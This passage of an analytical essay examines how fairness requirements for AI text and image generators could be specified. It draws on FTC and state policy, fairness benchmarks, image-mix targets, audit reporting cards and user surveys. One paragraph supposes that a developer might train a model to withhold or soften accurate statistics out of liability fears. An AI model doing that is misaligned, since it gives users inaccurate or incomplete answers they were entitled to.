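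The ACLU (2026) argues that rejecting a tenant or an applicant is conduct rather than a statement, and that the state may regulate conduct, so a law against discriminatory decisions doesn't compel anyone to say anything false. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, citing evidence of biased systems in housing, credit and employment.

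The FTC's argument is stronger where a developer is liable for what its customers do with its model. Steptoe quotes the agency's concern that Colorado's law covers output whose foreseeable use "could itself create a disparate impact". A landlord, for example, might ask a general assistant for eviction rates by neighbourhood. If the developer feared liability for the landlord's later decisions, it might train the model to withhold or soften accurate figures, and every other user who asked the same question would get a worse answer. A state could avoid this by placing the duty on the landlord, who makes the decision.

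The argument is much weaker for details that the user left open. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) describes the FTC's view that companies promise the "most faithful" output possible, but if a user asks only for a surgeon, the picture could be faithful to the workforce, to the training pictures or to nothing in particular. ZwillGen makes a similar point using the question "Who were the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century?" ChatGPT listed Franklin Roosevelt, Einstein and Martin Luther King, while Claude and Gemini listed Henry Ford instead of Einstein. None of the lists is wrong, so nobody can tell which company steered its model away from the best answer.

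ZwillGen goes too far, however, in suggesting that there is nothing to steer a model away from because every model results from design choices. The FTC could compare a company's stated purpose with its instructions to the people who trained the model. The experiment with perukers also showed that people learn from pictures of unfamiliar jobs. An adjusted mix might therefore mislead a user who wants to know who does such a job, but not one who needs an illustration for a leaflet. This difference makes a general rule hard to write. Pictures and stories are also closer to protected speech than hiring decisions are, and Techdirt objects to the whole proposal on free speech grounds.

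A company can remove much of the risk by telling its users. The FTC accepts that a clear and prominent notice can change what consumers expect, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Steptoe sees disclosure as a way to obey both the FTC and Colorado. As Sayyed (2026) argues in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, disclosure also weakens the claim that federal law overrides the state's. If a company can follow the state law and disclose that it is doing so, the state has not forced it to deceive anyone.

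## How should a fairness requirement be written?

A company can tell its users how it has corrected a model only if it knows what the correction was for, so a usable fairness requirement has to state which question the model is answering and for whom. "The model must be fair" is too vague for engineers to implement or auditors to check. "The model must treat all groups alike" is clearer but sometimes wrong. For example, a user who asks whom the United States can draft into the army needs to hear that the law covers men and not women.

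### Why one rule can't cover every use

Researchers wrote most definitions of fairness for programs that do one job, such as deciding who gets a loan. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that these definitions do not carry over to general-purpose language models.

Group fairness criteria, such as demographic parity, compare how a program treats different groups in a known population. Suppose a hiring program accepts everyone who scores at least 70 on a test. If 40% of men and 40% of women reach that score in one city, but 40% of men and 25% of women do in another, the program satisfies demographic parity only in the first city. An employer can check the program on its own applicants, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't know who the applicants will be. The developer can't get a population from the assistant's training text either, because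 the text isn't a list of people and their characteristics.

Another definition, fair representations, requires a system to convert each person's data into a form that hides, say, the person's sex but keeps as much other information as possible. That might suit a lender, but an assistant without this information couldn't help someone write an email about a conflict in which the colleagues' sex matters, and it might overlook a pregnancy when a doctor asks about a drug. Developers would also have to hide age, religion, nationality and much else, which would leave little information. Removing even one detail can make a text harder to understand. If a story mentions that Alice's childhood in Portugal made her trip to South America easy, readers can guess that she went to Brazil, but they couldn't if "Portugal" were removed.

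Anthis and colleagues also warn that a system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. Suppose a company uses a language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator. One team has the language model add "woman" to half of all requests for an engineer, assuming that the generator will otherwise draw men. Another team trains the generator to draw women half the time when the prompt leaves the sex open. Each team aimed for equal numbers, but 75% of the engineers will be women. The fairness requirement therefore has to apply to the finished product.

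The word "impossibility" in the title of Anthis and colleagues' paper overstates their argument. They acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically, and part of it concerns what developers cannot do with current methods. They think a model fair in every task would need precise changes to its parameters that take effect only during a particular task. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint correction for job applicants comes close to this because an employer could switch it off for other work. The argument does establish that no single test can certify a model as fair for everything people do with it.

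Anthis and colleagues would still test models, but one use at a time and with a specific harm in mind. They doubt that standard puzzles, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, reveal much about fairness. They want developers to share information on how people use their models, because outsiders otherwise can't tell which uses to test. There are too many combinations of use, population and characteristic for people to test by hand. They therefore also propose using language models to help write and grade the tests, although these models miss some problems too.

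### Facts, values and unstated aims

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to write such tests by dividing their questions into descriptive and normative ones. An example of a descriptive question is which of two groups is overrepresented among social workers' assistants, while an example of a normative question is whether employers should try harder to recruit one of the groups.

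A review of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring every difference between groups. More than half of the tests did not specify whether the model should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. For example, a test might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" without stating what the right completions would be. A request for a picture of a chief executive also doesn't specify which world to show, so the tester has to choose a standard before judging the pictures.

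Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, four descriptive and four normative. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One legal question concerns a shop that bans its staff from wearing headwear. The shop may forbid a baseball cap, but American law requires it to reasonably accommodate a hijab.

They score the answers in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference on which the model picks the right group. If it does so on 700 of 1,000, it scores 0.7. Contextual awareness also accounts for questions that call for equal treatment. It is the number of right picks divided by that number plus the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model names a group. If the model names a group on 300 of 1,000 such questions, it scores 700/(700 + 300), again 0.7. A model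 that named a group every time, and the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Guessing among the three possible answers gives about a third on both.

The test covered ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so greater capability alone may not fix the problem. However, the scores no longer describe the best models.

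Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models instructions that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, such as a warning that the law forbids using any protected characteristic. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now wrongly answered that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made the models also distinguish between groups that they should have treated alike. The experiment tested instructions rather than further training, so it doesn't show how a model trained to treat groups alike would behave.

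For descriptive questions, the requirement can simply be that the model answers correctly. For normative questions, it must state a value, which people may reject. For example, one of Wang's sets treats as correct the view that employers should try harder to recruit Black management analysts than white ones. Supporters of formal equality would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise testers to choose the sets that match their own commitments instead of averaging all eight.

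### Choosing a target for pictures

Studies of image generators usually compare the mix of people in the images with equal shares of each group or with the workforce. Smith and colleagues found in their review that researchers mostly don't defend these targets. *FairGen* (2025) presents a method for making a generator produce any mix, but declares the definition of a fair mix out of scope. That is reasonable, but somebody else then has to choose the mix.

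A developer who chooses the workforce as the benchmark still has to define the job. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four versions of Stable Diffusion with American statistics in which 46% of cleaners are women. That figure combines janitors, of whom about 29% are women, with maids and housekeepers, of whom about 89% are. The four versions drew women in 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners. A version that drew women in 20% of its pictures would be 26 percentage points below the combined figure but about nine below the figure for janitors.

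A fairness requirement also needs to say how far results may differ from the target. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which states an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which adds a pass mark. Exploratory studies can do without a pass mark, but Smith and colleagues think anyone who claims a model is fair needs one. The number of test pictures limits how strict the pass mark can be. If a generator draws women half the time, a test of 100 pictures will usually show between 40 and 60 women. To narrow that range to between 45% and 55%, a tester needs nearly 400 pictures for each prompt.

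A model can meet a numerical target and still serve a group badly. If half of its pictures of chief executives showed women, but all the women looked 25 and all the men looked 60, none of the pictures would show a woman who looked experienced. A developer who wants to prevent this has to set a target for age as well.

### Letting the user declare the mix

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a system that lets the user choose the target, which can be equal shares, the shares in a real population or some other mix. If the user wants real shares, GPT-4o supplies percentages with sources and a confidence score. In one example, it put doctors at 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures between them, so about 55 of every 100 doctors would come from the prompt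 for a white doctor and six from the prompt for a Black one. It also records the target, which lets others compare it with the results.

Nizam and Davis tested the system on 30 occupations and six other descriptions, such as a smiling person, using four older image generators. When the target was equal shares, the share of people with dark skin in one generator's pictures of high-status jobs rose from under 2% to 30%. To measure the overall effect, they calculated the shares of people with light, medium and dark skin, subtracted one third from each share, squared the differences and added them up. The score is 0 for an even mix and 0.67 if everyone has the same skin tone. This generator's average score fell from 0.129 to 0.030, and the reductions across the four generators ranged from 69% to 91%.

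EntiGen, an earlier method that also changes the prompt, overshot badly. Between 77% and 93% of the people in its pictures had dark skin, depending on the status of the job. Nizam and Davis attribute this to the training captions, which mention dark skin more often than light skin, so the generator reacts strongly to "dark" and hardly at all to "light". Similarly, captions mention that an engineer is a woman more often than they mention that an engineer is a man.

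A fairness requirement should define its target in the same categories used to measure the result. In Nizam and Davis's test, "equal shares" for occupations meant equal shares of the racial groups that GPT-4o had listed, but they measured skin tone. As they acknowledge, race and skin tone don't correspond exactly, so equal numbers of white, Asian, Black and other people need not produce equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. The scores show that the pictures became more varied, but not how closely they matched the declared target.

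They also had to decide when not to rely on existing data. For "a person suspected of a crime", the system ignores arrest statistics, which partly reflect how the police work, and aims for equal shares of six skin types. This is a judgement about the data as well as about fairness. User control also creates a risk, because someone could set a target that excludes every Black doctor. Declaring that target makes the exclusion visible but doesn't prevent it.

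### Recording how the test was done

Auditors who agree on a target can still reach opposite verdicts if they test different kinds of text. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026, *Position*) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted the texts that contained words from a list of stereotypes. The highest rate for any of the four groups was 23% in stories, 13% in notes on workplace incidents, 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants and 4% in personnel memos. With a threshold of 5%, an auditor who tested memos would clear the model, while one who tested stories would flag it.

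Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that fairness claims are hard to compare because researchers don't report enough about their tests. They propose that a standard document, a Fairness Card, accompany any model or product that developers release and any published claim that a model has become fairer. It has eight compulsory fields:

- the model, its version and how the product differs from the underlying model;
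- the intended users and uses, and those out of scope;
- the harms covered, and whose view of harm applies;
- the groups and combinations of groups tested;
- the prompts, settings and number of samples, and the treatment of refusals;
- the measures and pass marks;
- the corrections applied and their side effects;
- the plan for checking the model after release.

The requirement includes a field on refusals because auditors often discard them as missing data. If an assistant declines to write a joke about one religion but writes one about another, auditors who check only the finished jokes will miss the difference.

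The cards would make it harder to pass off a narrow test as a general one. But Vladimirova and colleagues admit that a company could still choose flattering prompts, and that a card can't settle which harms matter. None of the eight fields is explicitly for a reference population or the reason behind a target, so a company could fill in the whole card without explaining why it chose 50%. The results for Qwen may also reflect more than a reporting problem. Stories leave more room for stereotypes than memos do, so the model may actually be safer for writing memos than stories, as Anthis and colleagues would expect.

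### What users want

Developers could ask users what mix they prefer. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) surveyed 719 Americans. Participants first answered 15 questions about proportions among Americans. Six were about how many out of ten chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves or terrorists were men or women. The other nine, such as how many people suffer from depression, hid the purpose of the study. Each participant then saw 11 generated pictures of ten people from one of the six categories, ranging from no women to ten women, and chose the most appropriate picture.

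On average, people's choices stayed close to their estimates. This was true of men and women, and of people with more and less sexist attitudes. But the averages hide a good deal of disagreement, as the answers for two male-dominated jobs show:

| Preferred picture | Chief executives | Firefighters |
|---|---|---|
| More women than men | 16% | 10% |
| Equal numbers | 5% | 4% |
| More women than the participant's estimate, but fewer than half | 43% | 14% |
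| The same share as the estimate | 18% | 32% |
| Fewer women than the estimate | 12% | 37% |
| Not classified | 6% | 3% |

The study's title is only partly right for chief executives. Almost two thirds of participants wanted more women than they thought there were, compared with 28% for firefighters. On average, they believed 20% of chief executives were women and preferred a picture in which about a third were. Some may have tried to match their estimate but forgotten it, since two thirds of the near misses across all categories were off by exactly one person in ten. Even so, very few people in either group chose equal numbers, the target many researchers use.

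People's idea of reality may also be mistaken. Their estimate of 20% is well above the 11.2% of Fortune 500 companies that women run, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the question did not mention large companies. A developer who matched users' beliefs would reflect public opinion rather than the workforce. Also, 14% of all participants wanted all ten people in the picture to be of the majority sex, even though they knew that the category included both sexes. They may have wanted a typical example more than an accurate sample.

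The study covered only Americans and only one attribute, sex, and participants didn't hear arguments for the different targets before choosing. Richter and colleagues don't think preferences determine what is right, but they think a developer who departs from what users expect should openly state the values behind the choice.

### Which kinds of pluralism serve fidelity?

If users disagree, a developer might try to accommodate several views at once. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to do this. It can show the range of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a particular view, or give answers that match the distribution of views in a population.

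Of the possible fairness requirements, only matching a population's distribution is a form of fidelity, and that requirement must name the population. If 80% of a country's adults support a tax, about 80% of a matching model's answers about the tax will support it. A tester can't check this from a single answer and has to collect many.

A model that shows the range of reasonable answers would describe the case for and against the tax every time. This helps a reader understand the dispute, but it is a poor guide to what people have written, because it gives the 20% as much room as the 80% and leaves out views the developer considers unreasonable. Similarly, a page of pictures would show both women and men as chief executives, whatever their real shares.

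Users can steer a model toward fidelity or correction. A historian can ask for the attitudes of 1913 and a teacher for this year's workforce, if the model has learned enough about both. But the developer still needs a default for users who don't specify what they want.

### One request, four specifications

The request "show me a chief executive" could come from a teacher preparing a statistics lesson, a designer who needs a stock photo, a film-maker working on a drama set in 1955, or a school writing a careers leaflet. The table gives one possible specification for each, based on American companies and, for simplicity, considering only the executive's sex.

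| | Statistics lesson | Stock photo | 1955 drama | Careers leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of chief executives are women? | What could a chief executive look like? | Who would have run this company? | Could I do this job? |
| Reference population | Heads of Fortune 500 companies in 2026 | Adults who could hold the job | Heads of similar companies in 1955 | The pupils who will read it |
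| Target distribution | 56 women and 444 men | Equal numbers on each page of results | Nearly all men, unless the script implies otherwise | Equal numbers across the leaflet |
| User may override | Country, year and type of company, but not the resulting figure | Anyone's sex, and the overall mix | Any casting decision | The mix of people, but not the printed statistic |
| Disclosure | Source, date and definition | The default mix, and that it is not a statistic | That the default follows the period | The real share, next to the pictures |

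The statistics lesson asks a descriptive question, so the model should not correct the answer for inequality or leave the proportions to chance. If a generator drew each person separately, with an 11.2% chance of a woman, about 30% of pages with ten people would show no women. A chart with 500 small figures, 56 of them women, would show the proportion exactly. If the teacher asks about another country, the model should look up that country's figure instead of adjusting the American one.

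Equal numbers of women and men on a page give a designer looking for a stock photo a real choice. The designer makes the final decision and hasn't asked how many women run companies. Equal numbers are the most debatable of the four targets, because few of Richter's participants preferred them. But the participants were choosing a single group portrait, whereas the designer is choosing one person from several pictures. If the product can show only one picture, it could first ask who the designer has in mind.

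The drama's setting determines most of what the prompt leaves open. Few women ran large American companies in 1955, and a film about a woman whom the board passes over needs a convincing board. A developer who applied the stock photo rule here would repeat Gemini's mistake with the German soldiers. To set an exact target, the developer would need figures for 1955. The words "similar companies" matter because a small family business may have been more likely than a car manufacturer to have a woman in charge. The film-maker can still cast a woman, since a drama doesn't have to match the historical record.

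The careers leaflet is the only one of the four that needs both a correction and an accurate figure. Its pictures show pupils that the job is open to them, and equal numbers avoid suggesting that it suits one sex better. A single woman might be enough to show what is possible, but half the pictures should show women because about half the readers are girls. Pupils may know little about who runs companies and could take the pictures as evidence, as adults did with perukers, so the leaflet should also state that women run about 11% of the largest American companies.

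The specifications also have different aims. The leaflet and the stock photos are meant to show equal shares, while the lesson and the drama are meant only to avoid exaggerating a gap. An auditor could test all four, but would need a different pass mark for each. The count in the lesson must be exact. For the stock photos, an auditor could check several hundred pages for equal numbers of women and men, and check that the women are not consistently younger.

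### Who should choose?

For the statistics lesson, someone has to choose the population, but no one should choose the share of women. For the other uses, the organisation that deploys the model is usually best placed to choose that share. A school knows who will read its leaflet, and parents and teachers can complain to it. The model's developer doesn't know the readers or the purpose. The developer's main duty is to keep the model accurate enough to answer the teacher and flexible enough to follow the film-maker's instructions.

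When a request arrives without context, the developer has to choose how to respond. It could show several pictures or ask a question, but if it has to pick one picture, it should publish the default and the reason for it. Surveys like Richter's can inform that choice but should not decide it alone, because a majority might prefer pictures that leave a minority out. Members of the groups in the pictures should also have a say, preferably through representatives the developer hasn't picked.

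Users should control details that mainly affect themselves. They have less right to control what others will take as fact, so the school may change the pictures in its leaflet but not the percentage. This doesn't apply to choosing a real chief executive from real candidates, where equality law limits what the company, the developer and the user may decide.

### Where a conflict remains

Even a careful specification can't stop people from reusing an output for other purposes. If a designer publishes the stock photo and a pupil copies it into a project on women in business without the note about the default mix, a picture that suited the designer will mislead the pupil's classmates. Developers can attach a label to the file, but people may not read it.

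Organisations can also each make a reasonable choice about their own pictures and together produce a result that nobody chose and nobody is responsible for. If every photo library and careers service shows equal numbers of men and women as chief executives, pictures online will show a larger share of women than really hold the job, and both people and future models may learn that false share. If they all match the workforce instead, girls will see few women in charge wherever they look.

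The disagreement over the default is also likely to last. Among Richter's participants, 64% wanted a larger share of women among the chief executives than they believed there was, and 30% wanted the same share or a smaller one. A developer can explain its choice to those who disagree and let them change it, but it can't satisfy both groups with the same picture.
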